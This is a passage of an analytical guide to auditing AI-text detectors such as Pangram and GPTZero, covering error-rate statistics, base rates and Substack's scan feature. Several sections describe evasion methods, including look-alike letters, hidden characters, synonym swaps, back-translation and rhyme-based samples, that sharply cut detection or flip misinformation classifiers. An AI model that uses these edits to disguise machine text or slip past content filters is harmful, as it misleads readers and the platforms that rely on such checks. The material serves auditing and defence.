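Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to detect AI text. GPTZero became useless at that cap, even though its AUROC was at least 0.96 for every genre and model.

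GPTZero's collapse under the 0.5% cap looks worse than it is. It flagged 0.71% of human texts at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human texts must have scored near the top of the scale, alongside most of the AI texts. It could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. On 1,992 texts, the cap allows nine false positives, and GPTZero had about five too many. With so few errors, its true false positive rate on writing like this could be from about 0.4% to 1.2%, so a new sample might have put it under the cap. The test does show that users have little room to make GPTZero stricter, which is a disadvantage for a newsroom that wants to.

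Jabarian and Imas also tried a false positive cap of 0.01%, but 1,992 texts are too few to test it. A single false positive among them gives a rate of 0.05%, which is what they recorded for Pangram under this cap.

A cap also has to specify what counts as a flag. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero's false positive rate on old essays rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence. A publisher that sets a cap for "AI" verdicts but also questions writers about "mixed" ones hasn't checked the error rate of the flags it acts on.

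### What the rates mean in a million posts

Precision is the share of flags that are right. If p is the share of posts that are AI-written, then

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Imagine a platform with a million posts, of which 1% are AI-written, and a detector that catches 90% of those. There are 10,000 AI posts, so the detector catches 9,000 and misses 1,000. The number of false flags depends on what it does with the other 990,000:

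| FPR | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 99 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 15% | 9,000 | 148,500 | 6% | 85.1% |

At an FPR of 1%, more than half of the flags are wrong, because human posts outnumber AI posts 99 to one. The detector is 98.9% accurate, while a tool that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate. If moderators spent five minutes on each of the 18,900 flags, they would need 1,575 hours, most of it for posts written by people. The bottom row is plausible too, since three of the four research detectors that Dutta and colleagues ran on old political comments had false positive rates around 15%.

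The same detector's flags are right much more often where AI text is common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that in August 2026 models had written or edited text on 29.5% of pages on .com sites but only 5.8% of pages on .gov sites. At 90% TPR and 1% FPR, a flag would be right 97% of the time on .com pages and 85% of the time on .gov pages. A reader who sees the same badge on a government notice and on a shopping site has no way of knowing that it is less reliable on the notice.

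The cost of catching each AI-written text also depends on the base rate. Jabarian and Imas divide the fee for scanning a text by the share of AI texts that the tool catches, and get about 2.3 cents for Pangram, 4.2 for Originality.ai and 5.8 for GPTZero. These figures assume that every text scanned is AI-written. If only one in 100 is, the platform pays for 100 scans for each AI text among them, and Pangram's cost rises to about $2.28 per AI text caught.

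### How many texts it takes to check a claim

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If it wrongly flags a share p of human texts, the chance that it flags none of n independent human texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so an auditor who finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n.

In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, which puts the upper limit on their false positive rate at about 0.6%. That limit is too low, because the passages came from only 99 authors, and a detector that misjudges one passage by an author is more likely to misjudge the others. If each author counts as a single observation, the limit is 3%.

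Pangram claims about one false positive in 10,000 texts. To confirm this, an auditor would need to run it on about 30,000 human-written texts without a single false positive. Confirming it separately for non-native writers, or for articles about crime, would take another 30,000 texts for each group. At the prices Jabarian and Imas recorded in 2025, running 30,000 news articles through Pangram would have cost about $690, but finding 30,000 recent articles that people demonstrably wrote without AI would cost far more.

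A sample of 30,000 is also only enough if the tool's true error rate is well below the claimed rate. A detector with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 would make three errors in 30,000 texts on average and have only a 5% chance of making none. The Algorithmic Bridge's *On Substack-Pangram Partnership* reports the company's estimate for Pangram 4 as 0.0041%, or one in about 24,000. Confirming this figure would take 73,000 texts without an error. Even if the estimate is right, Pangram 4 would make at least one mistake in 30,000 texts about 71% of the time, and after one mistake the upper limit on its error rate rises to 0.016%. So an auditor should plan for more texts than the 3/n rule suggests and shouldn't treat a single error as proof that the maker lied.

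*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports what is probably the largest outside check so far. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, or about one in 10,000, so with 95% confidence its false positive rate on such pages is below 0.03%. The company's lower estimate of 0.0041% could still be correct, since a detector with that rate would flag two or more pages in a sample this size about one time in five.

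Measuring how often a detector misses AI text takes fewer texts than measuring how often it wrongly flags human text, because misses are more common. If a tool catches 900 of 1,000 AI texts, its actual true positive rate (TPR) is probably between 88% and 92%.

### From the flagged share to the true share

A researcher who wants to know how much AI text is in circulation, and not who wrote which text, can tolerate a worse detector. The flagged share of a large collection is made up of correct and false flags:

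flagged share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Solving for p gives the estimated true share:

p = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan-Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the million posts above, the detector with 1% FPR flags 18,900, or 1.89%. The formula gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), which is 1%, the true prevalence, even though more than half of the flags are wrong.

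The accuracy of the result depends on the two error rates. If the detector's true FPR on these posts were 1.5%, the same 1.89% would imply that only 0.4% were AI-written, and with an FPR of 2% the estimate would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction for a different task, sets negative estimates to zero. It also reports an untested assumption that error rates measured on one kind of comparison hold for another.

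Researchers sometimes simplify the formula. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimated how many scientific preprints came from AI models. It measured false positives on papers from 2020 to 2022 and assumed that the detector missed no AI papers. That assumption lowers the estimate. If a detector flags 10% of papers and has a false positive rate of 1%, the true share is 9.1% if it catches every AI paper but 13% if it catches only 70%.

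#### Two estimates of AI text on the web

Before choosing a detector for *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests of Pangram 3, Binoculars, Desklib and DivEye. They compared the detectors on texts of different lengths, on plain text and the same text inside a web page's code, on three families of AI models, on older and newer OpenAI models, and on five languages. Binoculars caught all the plain AI texts but only 88.6% of them inside web code. DivEye was poor at separating human from AI text outside English. They chose Pangram because it was the most consistent, except that it missed text from two obsolete OpenAI models.

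They then took English pages archived between August 2022 and May 2025, extracted the longest paragraph from each and ran it through Pangram. By mid-2025, Pangram classified about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pangram gave the researchers a grant to use its software, but they say they applied for it only after choosing the detector.

Testing several detectors first is good practice, but this test could only rank them because it had just 20 human texts for each range of lengths. A tool that makes no errors on 20 texts could still have a false positive rate of 14%. The reasons for preferring Pangram to Desklib are also weaker than they look. Desklib did about as well on length and model family, and better on older models. Pangram did better on web code and languages, which Dolezal and colleagues considered more important because archived pages are multilingual.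 But they stripped out the code and kept only English text before running the main analysis.

The 35% figure was not corrected for detector errors. This probably matters little, because Pangram flagged almost nothing from before ChatGPT, which suggests a low false positive rate on these pages. Even with a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 95%, the corrected figure would be 33%.

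Fifty people in the study also checked factual claims from the sampled sites. Months with more AI text did not have a significantly higher share of false claims, but with only 33 monthly samples, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* did correct for errors and put the share at about 24% of pages in August 2026, with a range of 22.9% to 24.4%. This is compatible with the 35% because the 24% covers all languages and includes old pages that are still online. The researchers combined Pangram's open model with Binoculars and estimated separate false positive rates by language, page length and type of site. Their false positive measurements on web pages show why separate rates were necessary. Suppose the open model flags 30% of a group of pages and catches 72.5% of AI text. The true share of AI text would be 37.5% if the pages were only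 in English, where the model's FPR is 4.5%, but 3.4% if they mixed English with another language, where its FPR is 28.5%.

The researchers also excluded a benchmark made from the same collection as the open model's training data, on which the model did almost perfectly. Including it would have raised the model's estimated TPR from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share of AI text on the web by about 20%. They left Pangram 4 out of the estimate as well, because it tended to miss the same AI texts as Pangram's open model. An editor who runs a suspicious article through two detectors from one company should likewise not treat the results as independent.

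### Who pays for the errors

Measurements alone can't show where to set the threshold. A missed piece of propaganda does a little harm to many readers, while wrongly flagging a post can do a lot of harm to its writer. Somebody has to decide how many missed posts are as bad as one false accusation.

Rules that look neutral also weigh false accusations against misses. Youden's J, which Jabarian and Imas used for their main comparison, gives equal weight to one percentage point of TPR and one of FPR. In the million posts, one point of TPR is 100 AI posts and one point of FPR is 9,900 human posts. A platform that set its threshold this way would accept up to 99 wrongly flagged human posts to catch one more AI post. An editor who thinks one false accusation is as bad as ten misses should act only when a text is at least 91% likely to be AI-written (10/11). At a 1% base rate, flags from the detector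 with 0.01% FPR meet that standard on average, but flags from the one with 1% FPR fall far short.

Readers of Requarth's newsletter, discussing the same detector, disagreed about how much false flags matter. One thought a false flag is mostly a nuisance outside universities, where it can't lead to formal penalties. Another objected that innocent people "get attacked and possibly ruined" and considered that enough to settle the matter. Requarth accepts both as positions on how much risk is tolerable and who should bear it, provided people start from current evidence about the detector.

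The harm a false flag does also depends on what happens next. Requarth compares Pangram to fingerprint analysis. In one of the better studies, FBI-affiliated fingerprint examiners made a false match about once in 1,000 comparisons. Courts can tolerate that rate because defendants can cross-examine the expert and appeal. A writer whose score is circulating as a screenshot has no such protection. In October 2026, days after announcing its winning story, the Caine Prize for African Writing put the story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* describes the case and notes that the story's author denies using AI and that the organisers had not reached a conclusion.

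One of Requarth's readers suggested a gentler penalty, which is to let people choose to see more human writing in their feeds. A writer who was falsely flagged would then lose some readers but would not be publicly accused. Requarth thinks this is reasonable but worries about writers such as Emma Klint, who is not a native English speaker and uses AI to keep hold of her thoughts while she writes. The detector would correctly flag her text, and she would lose readers without knowing why, while people publishing careless AI text could keep rewriting it until it passed.

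## Testing the detector on edited text

Someone who wants AI-generated text to pass as human can keep editing it until a detector classifies it as human-written. Edits intended to change the verdict while keeping the meaning are called adversarial edits. Innocent edits can also change the verdict, such as when writers correct grammar, translate, trim, or paste text between programs. Error rates measured on unedited text don't cover either kind of edit, so an auditor runs the detector again on edited copies of the test texts.

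### Why small edits move the score

A detector works on character codes and tokens, not on the page a reader sees. If someone replaces a Latin letter with a Cyrillic one of the same shape, the word looks unchanged, but the detector may split it into unusual tokens. Extra spaces and invisible zero-width characters can also have this effect.

These edits can make a text look either more human or more machine-written to a detector that measures predictability. Unfamiliar tokens are hard to predict, which makes a text look human. But a hidden character that recurs throughout a text soon becomes easy to predict, which probably explains why it can make the text look machine-written. The effect also depends on which model supplies the word probabilities, so an auditor can't predict it from the name of the method. In an October 2026 study by Shill and Nandi, look-alike letters raised Fast-DetectGPT's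 AUROC from 0.72 to 0.96 with GPT-2, but lowered it from 0.83 to 0.52 with GPT-Neo, a larger model.

Replacing words with synonyms has a more consistent effect, because most synonyms are less probable than the words a model picked. In the earlier example, "The dog chased the cat" had a perplexity of 10, with a probability of 0.05 for "chased". If "pursued" has a probability of 0.001 and the other words' probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 22. A trained classifier uses style and word choice across the whole text, so replacing a few words leaves most of its cues in place.

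Paraphrasing changes whole sentences. It can remove the stylistic patterns of the model that wrote the text, but if another model does the paraphrasing, it adds its own.

### Editing the human texts as well

Most tests of edited text change only the AI texts and compare them with untouched human ones. A detector can then do well by recognising the edit instead of the author. Shill and Nandi avoided this problem by making the same edits to both. They took 1,440 human and 720 AI texts from each of two public test sets, RAID and DetectRL, and used 11 kinds of edit on the RAID texts and seven on the DetectRL texts. They set each of nine detectors to flag 1% of unedited human texts and kept that threshold for all the edited texts.

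The table shows how five of the detectors performed on the RAID texts. In each cell, the first number is the share of AI texts the detector caught, and the second is the share of human texts it flagged as AI.

| Detector | Unedited | Hidden characters | Look-alike letters | Extra spaces | Synonyms | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% / 1% | 80% / 62% | 16% / 0% | 62% / 0% | 30% / 0% | 68% / 14% |
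| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% / 1% | 6% / 2% | 8% / 1% | 49% / 0% | 22% / 0% | 59% / 20% |
| Average log-likelihood | 21% / 1% | 95% / 98% | 11% / 0% | 14% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
| RADAR | 24% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 13% / 1% | 16% / 1% | 21% / 3% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 17% / 1% | 19% / 7% |

Average log-likelihood ranks texts just as perplexity does. When Shill and Nandi put hidden characters only into the AI texts, its AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.996, so it looked almost perfect. When they put them into the human texts too, the AUROC fell to 0.576, not much better than guessing, and the detector flagged 98% of the edited human texts. Binoculars also flagged 886 of the 1,440 human texts with hidden characters, compared with six of the 720 unedited ones.

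Across both test sets, editing only the AI texts raised the AUROC in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and edit, and 31 of these gains were statistically significant. Editing both kinds of text produced no significant gains and 93 significant losses.

Upgrading a detector can make it more likely to flag edited human text as AI-generated. Shill and Nandi found that Fast-DetectGPT separated unedited texts better with the Falcon models its developers recommend than with GPT-Neo. But with the Falcon models it flagged 99.9% of the human texts with hidden characters, compared with 2% with GPT-Neo.

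The 98% rate shows that the near-perfect score came from detecting the edit. It isn't the rate at which any detector accuses ordinary people, because few honest writers have hidden characters in their work. An innocent writer is at risk if somebody else makes the edit, for example to discredit a genuine document by posting a detector's verdict on it. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that people can deliberately write text that a watermark detector mistakes for a model's. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so it nearly always ranked the human text as more machine-like than the watermarked text.

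Polishing is a much more common edit. In the DetectRL dataset, Binoculars flagged 14% of polished human texts and Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-Neo flagged 13%, although both used thresholds meant to flag 1%. These flags are errors only if a polished text still counts as human.

Trimming a text is also an edit, and it can change a detector's results. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts of that length, so the higher rate is not clear evidence of better detection. An editor who pastes only the suspicious opening paragraph of an article into a detector may get a similarly unreliable result.

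### Synonyms and paraphrases

The synonym edit changed about a fifth of the words in a typical text and cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. It also moved the scores of human-written texts towards "human", so it caused almost no false positives. The edit lowered AUROC by less than 0.03 for both trained classifiers that Shill and Nandi tested, which supports their conclusion that synonyms barely affect such classifiers. But RADAR's detection rate fell by a third, from 24% to 16%.

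A paraphrasing model from 2023 raised Binoculars' AUROC on the RAID texts from 0.854 to 0.935 but lowered its detection rate from 74% to 68%. Both can happen because the detection threshold is near the top of the human scores. Paraphrasing made the AI texts' scores more alike. The lowest-scoring AI texts moved above many human texts, which raised the AUROC, while some of the highest-scoring ones dropped below the threshold. Hidden characters raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.96 but reduced its detection rate to zero.

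The paraphraser lowered the detection rates of all nine detectors on the RAID texts, but raised the rates of five on the DetectRL texts, including Binoculars' rate, which rose from 73% to 78%. The effect of this edit on a detector can therefore vary with the texts used in the test.

Shill and Nandi's DetectRL results suggest that back-translation (translating a text into another language and back) can be a worse problem for detectors than synonyms, which they present as the most serious one remaining. Back-translation cut Binoculars' detection rate from 73% to 9%. RADAR still caught 43% of the AI texts after back-translation but flagged 37% of the human ones, a false-positive rate that should worry anyone who uses such a tool on translated news.

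Rewriting systems trained specifically against detectors can do more damage than any of these general-purpose edits.

### Cleaning the text first

Software can undo some edits before the text reaches the detector. Shill and Nandi removed hidden characters, turned look-alike letters back into Latin ones and reduced repeated spaces to one. Detection of texts with hidden characters returned to its original level for every detector, and the share of human texts flagged by the average log-likelihood detector fell from 98% back to about 1%. Detection returned to between 86% and 104% of its original level for texts with look-alike letters, and to between 90% and 100% for texts with extra spaces.

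Cleaning the text did not help against synonym substitution, because a synonym is an ordinary word and software cannot determine which word it replaced. The same is true of paraphrase and back-translation.

More aggressive cleaning wasn't better. When Shill and Nandi replaced their own 47-entry list of look-alike characters with a standard list of 1,861, the share of unedited RAID texts that the software altered rose from 3% to 15%, and four of the nine detectors flagged more unedited human texts. Their texts were all in English. Converting look-alikes would corrupt real words in an article that quotes Russian or Greek, and removing invisible characters would corrupt Persian text, which uses them in its normal spelling.

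Differences in how detectors clean text may explain some older results for commercial tools. In their 2024 benchmark, Dugan and colleagues put look-alike letters into AI texts, and Originality.ai's detection rate fell from 85% to 9%, while GPTZero's fell only from 66.5% to 66.2%. GPTZero may already have been converting the letters back. Both products have changed since, but an auditor who finds a drop like Originality.ai's should clean the texts and run them again before concluding that the detector itself is weak.

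Another possible defence is to paraphrase every text before scoring it, since an attacker can't control what the paraphraser will write. Shill and Nandi tried this on 100 human and 100 AI texts, making five paraphrases of each. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphraser had overwritten much of the evidence about the original author.

### Indicator's attempt to fool Pangram

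All nine detectors in that study are open research tools, and the AI texts come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Commercial detectors may perform better or worse. Jabarian and Imas, for example, found that a humanizer evaded GPTZero far more often than it evaded Pangram.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested the detector Pangram on 2,154 samples in 2026. In early trials, its reporter noticed that Pangram tended to label AI text as human when the text rhymed or repeated itself. The reporter then used this weakness to build a set of 588 AI-written samples, and Pangram labelled 86% of them human. Slightly changing the word order in short passages could also reverse Pangram's label.

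The reporter was still "relatively impressed" by how well Pangram withstood the attacks. That is understandable, because the 86% came only after a search for a method that worked, and that method used rhyme and repetition, which would look peculiar in a news report. The reporter was more concerned that people treat a detector's result as final when it should be one part of a wider investigation.

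The reporter chose the samples for a feature that Pangram was already known to handle badly, so the 86% is also not an everyday error rate. Suppose that one AI text in 1,000 has this feature, and that the detector misses 86% of those and 1% of the rest. It would then miss about 1.1% of all AI texts. But a propagandist who knows the trick could use it in every text and would get past the detector 86% of the time. The weakness matters more for propaganda such as slogans and songs, which can rhyme without looking suspicious.

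An auditor needs to test the detector on a random sample of real AI text to measure how well it works against people who aren't trying to evade it, and also search for weaknesses to find out how much effort evasion takes.

### A limit on any detector

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that there is a mathematical limit to how well any detector can work. The limit depends on how much human and AI text differ, which they measure with total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest value that any rule for flagging texts could achieve for the share of AI texts it flags minus the share of human texts it flags. It is 0 if people and AI models produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

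By this definition, a detector's TPR can never exceed its FPR plus TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Plotting the highest possible TPR against every FPR from 0 to 1 gives a line that starts at TV, climbs to 1 and stays there. The area under that line is the highest possible AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2, this limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an explainer on the mathematics of detection, gives the same limit as an error rate. If half the texts are AI-written, the best possible detector is wrong (1 − TV)/2 of the time, or 40% here. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate only if TV is at least 0.89.

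The theorem is correct, so the dispute is over how large TV is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve. They found this in two experiments, neither of which involved a modern chatbot. In one, they trained small neural networks to imitate artificial three-token texts. In the other, they used GPT-2 models of increasing size and merged the whole vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation possible.

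By the same inequality, a detector's measured TPR minus its FPR gives a minimum for TV. Allowing for sampling error, Pangram's results in Epoch AI's test imply a TV of about 0.99 for plainly prompted AI writing and at least about 0.90 for imitations of well-known writers. The pessimistic assumption therefore looks wrong for the ordinary output of 2026 models. But every edit produces a different kind of AI text with its own TV, which may be low even if the TV was high before editing.

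#### More text as a reply

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but point out that an investigator often has more than one text. Suppose AI and human posts differ only in one feature, which appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human ones, so TV is 0.2. With one post, the best guess is wrong 40% of the time. With 25 independent posts from the same account, a majority vote is wrong about 15% of the time, and with 101 posts about 2%. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so if TV halves, the investigator needs four times as many.

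Experiments support the idea that detection improves with more text. When a simple classifier was given two texts from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. This gain is surprisingly large. Combining two independent scores would give about 0.81 if the scores followed bell curves, so some of the gain may come from how the researchers built the pairs. In another test, paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect than shorter ones.

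This reply works best for an account or website that publishes a lot. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review of detection methods, recommends joining several short posts by one author for the same reason. It doesn't help an editor with a single submission, or a platform facing a campaign that spreads its posts over thousands of accounts. *Who Wrote This?* also notes that more text from the same source can't make the best possible detector worse, but doesn't necessarily reduce its error to zero.

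The result's weakest assumption is that the texts are independent, which *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) identifies as a condition. One person's posts share a style, just as one site's articles do, so if that style looks machine-written, collecting more posts increases confidence in a false accusation instead of making one less likely. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their formula to related texts, which increases the number of texts needed, but an auditor would still have to test whole accounts of known authorship to see how often such false accusations occur.

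### Edits that hide false content

Edits can also get false stories past software that assesses content. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, tested misinformation classifiers on four tasks: recognising hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. For each task they trained four classifiers and used eight automated editing methods on about 400 texts. In one case, a classifier labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95% confidence. After 26 attempts, the editing software had changed "Despite" to "Given", and the classifier labelled the sentence as not propaganda with 55% confidence.

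The most successful method changed 90% of the verdicts on hyperpartisan news, 84% on propaganda, 83% on claims and 62% on rumours, averaged over the four classifiers. These figures count every changed verdict, including wrong ones that became right. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant to attack. On the claims task, the best attack on a 7-billion-parameter model scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT, a much smaller and older model.

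Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the edited texts and judged that 82.5% had kept their meaning. They had picked the texts with the best automatic scores, so the share among all the edited texts is probably lower. In one of the failures, the software changed a film's release year from 1986 to 1987. The edited claim was false, so a classifier would have been right to change its verdict.

The tests also gave the attacker unlimited attempts and access to the classifier's exact confidence, which platforms rarely provide. Long texts needed hundreds or thousands of attempts each, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what a typical propagandist could do. Even so, Przybyła and colleagues reasonably recommend testing any content filter this way before using it, and using it to prioritize content for human moderators rather than to make the final decision.

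#### Automated fact-checkers

Rewording a claim can mislead even a fact-checker that looks up evidence. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, tested three models that judge claims against Wikipedia, giving them the correct evidence. On a set of short claims, the best model was right 94% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 85% with synonyms, 87% with typos, 91% with paraphrase and 92% with back-translation. Rewording the claims in a persuasive style lowered it to 76%, or to 16% when the researchers picked the most damaging of 15 persuasive versions of each claim.

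Evidence changed which mistakes this model made. Without evidence, it accepted 31% of the false claims it had caught before they were persuasively reworded. With evidence, it accepted only 7% of such claims, but it rejected 39% of the true claims it had accepted before rewording. A test that edited only false claims would have made the model with evidence look robust. To check whether rewording had changed the claims' meaning, Leite and colleagues had people judge a sample without seeing the originals. They dropped eight of 23 persuasion techniques because too few of the reworded claims kept their original truth value.

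In ordinary use, a fact-checker has to find its own evidence, and edits to a claim can make that harder. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which rewriting claims in casual language reduced the share of relevant documents a search tool found from 90% to 72%. Edits to the evidence can also cause errors. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model's accuracy on English claims fell from 80% to 56% when researchers removed parts of the evidence, and to 22% when they made misleading changes to it. If a fact-checker relies on pages anyone can edit, testing it only on edited claims would miss its vulnerability to edited evidence.

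Some of these weaknesses are fixable. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) found that models became much less vulnerable to altered number expressions after training on claims that contained them. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) traced most failures in its tests to problems with the labels, and warns that a gap of less than five percentage points between systems may reflect those problems rather than a difference in ability.

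### A protocol for edited text

1. **Fix the threshold first.** The auditor sets it on unedited human texts, or uses the product's own labels, and leaves it alone afterwards. Choosing a new threshold for each edit would hide any rise in false positives.

2. **Edit both classes.** Every edit goes into the human texts as well as the AI texts. The list should include things people do innocently, such as proofreading, translating and trimming, alongside adversarial edits. The auditor runs the detector as sold and then again on cleaned copies, to find out whether a failure has an easy fix.

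3. **Check the meaning.** Automatic similarity scores can miss a changed date or a lost "not", so people should read a random sample from each kind of edit. They shouldn't know the detector's verdicts. The auditor decides beforehand how many altered meanings would disqualify an edit.

4. **Report each edit separately.** For each one, the report gives the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts flagged, with their margins of error and the lengths and AI models involved. An average can hide the result that matters most. A detector that catches 95% of AI texts after nine kinds of edit and none after a tenth has an average of 85.5%, but anyone trying to evade it will use the tenth.

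5. **Repeat after each update.** A new version may fix one weakness and introduce another. The auditor reruns the old texts for comparison and adds new ones that the maker can't have trained on.

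## Testing the detector as the platform runs it

An auditor who tests a detector through its maker's website chooses the texts, their length and the version of the model, but on a platform the operator makes those choices. The operator also decides what users see, how a score affects a post and how the writer can contest it, so two platforms that license the same model can expose their users to very different errors.

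A platform's settings sometimes keep a detector's mistakes from reaching readers. In *Does Pangram Work on Substack?* (Karo, 2026), a newsletter writer tested Pangram on texts of known origin, and it labelled two transcripts of speech from meetings, 65 and 52 words long, as 100% AI-generated. Substack scans only texts of more than 100 words, so its readers would not have seen either error.

How a platform sets up the detector can also cause mistakes. In its notes on version 3.3, described in *Holoalphabetic Sentences*, Pangram advises users to remove headers, footers and other extra formatting before a scan. A Substack reader who starts a scan by pressing a button can't do that, so the result depends on which parts of the page Substack sends to Pangram. An auditor could publish the same article with and without a long footer and compare the scores.

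### How Substack set up its detector

Substack announced its partnership with Pangram on 21 July 2026 in "Against Claudefishing", a post by its chief executive, Chris Best. "Claudefishing" is his word for passing off a chatbot's writing as a person's. In a passage quoted by Racket News, Best wrote that readers could scan posts, comments, replies and notes (short posts in Substack's feed). The reader picks "scan for AI text" from a menu and gets a percentage, which is shown to no one else. The scan works only on texts of more than 100 words and excludes anything published before the launch, which McPhee (2026), in *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature*, puts at 4.30pm that day.

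Substack writers can scan their drafts before publishing and add a "How I make this" statement about their methods. They can also switch detection off, before or after publication, and report a scan they think is wrong, a spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'*. The spokesperson added that the tools don't affect how new readers come across a post. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Substack included ranking in its announcement only among the ideas it is considering for later.

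At launch, writers had to switch detection off for each post because there was no setting for a whole publication, as haverin complained in *This is the Line*. A reader who tries to scan a post with detection switched off sees a notice that detection is unavailable.

Substack shows a percentage without saying what score counts against a writer, so each reader picks a threshold. Some readers may ignore a 30% score that others would screenshot and post to accuse the writer. An auditor who counts only scores above 50% would miss those accusations, and should also report how many human-written texts scored above zero.

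### The case for the button and the case against

Best argues that readers are misled when they give their attention to something they believe a person wrote but that has no human thought behind it. He doesn't oppose AI itself, and says Substack uses it for software, research and translation. He also concedes that Pangram can't tell whether real care went into a piece, as The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* reports.

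Many writers objected anyway. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, said that one false accusation could damage a reputation almost beyond repair. Monica Hebert, who uses AI but supplies her own stories and arguments, wrote, "The presence of AI does not prove the absence of a human." Her complaint is about what readers infer from the score, so it would apply even if every scan were correct.

An experiment described by Tech Trenches supports part of this worry. Haoran Chu and colleagues showed invented college applications to 644 Americans. When participants thought AI had written an application, they rated the applicant lower on competence, sociability and morality. They were also more likely to suspect international students. The participants had no detector, so the study doesn't show how people react to a detector's percentage on Substack.

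Others doubt that the feature can keep working. The developer Perry Metzger argued that anyone with access to a detector can train an AI model to evade it, and the researcher Mor Naaman expects writers to scan their own work and find ways around the tool. Substack makes this easier by letting writers scan drafts. According to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of an interview with Pangram's founder, some users already change their prompts until Pangram returns 0%. An auditor can measure how hard the detector is to evade by having testers rewrite AI drafts with access to the draft scanner and counting the attempts they need to avoid detection.

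The opt-out has a similar flaw. A writer who expects a false flag can disable the scan, but so can someone who publishes raw chatbot text, and readers see the same notice in both cases. A commenter quoted in helmur's *I Analyzed 693 Comments on Substack's AI Detection Post* said that disabling detection now reads as an admission.

### One essay, three verdicts

Two days before the launch, the essayist deBoer published contradictory results from Pangram. A reader had accused him of using AI for a section of about 300 words in an old essay. Pangram labelled that section 100% AI-generated and the whole essay, about 5,000 words, 100% human, both with high confidence. When deBoer cut the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labelled those human too. He says he wrote the whole essay without AI.

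He then added 71 words from ChatGPT to 239 words he had written in 2017. About 23% of the result was AI-written, but Pangram returned 100%.

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, replied the day before the launch. Tech Trenches reports that he said version 3.3 separately judges segments of roughly 150 to 350 words. DeBoer's mixed passage had 310 words, so it could fit into one segment and get one label. Spero called this "not ideal" and said changes were coming.

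The way the software divides text into segments probably also explains much of the contradiction over the essay. When it scans all 5,000 words, the disputed section may fall across two segments and share each with neighbouring text, whereas on its own the section fills a segment. But if deBoer's account is true, the 100% AI verdict is still wrong, because the model misjudged human writing, and the whole-essay scan hid the error.

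Pangram 4, released the same month, is supposed to handle mixed texts better. An auditor can check this on Substack by inserting a 300-word AI passage into human essays of 5,000 words, and then publishing the passage alone. The correct AI share is about 6% for the essays and 100% for the passage. The same test with a human passage would show whether deBoer's problem persists.

DeBoer also set out to trick Pangram, and in around fifteen minutes he wrote roughly a hundred words that it flagged as AI. Spero responds that people can trick any classifier, including airport scanners. Tech Trenches points out that an airport scanner alerts an operator, who opens the bag. On Substack, the score goes straight to the reader. But like Indicator's rhyming samples, DeBoer's deliberate trick doesn't show how often the tool fails in ordinary use.

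A writer's chance of being falsely flagged depends on both the detector's error rate and how much they publish. DeBoer has published about 1,200 posts since ChatGPT appeared. At 0.19%, one of the false positive rates Pangram has reported, he could expect two or three false flags. At the company's more usual figure of one in 10,000, he would have an 11% chance of at least one.

### Efficacy and effectiveness

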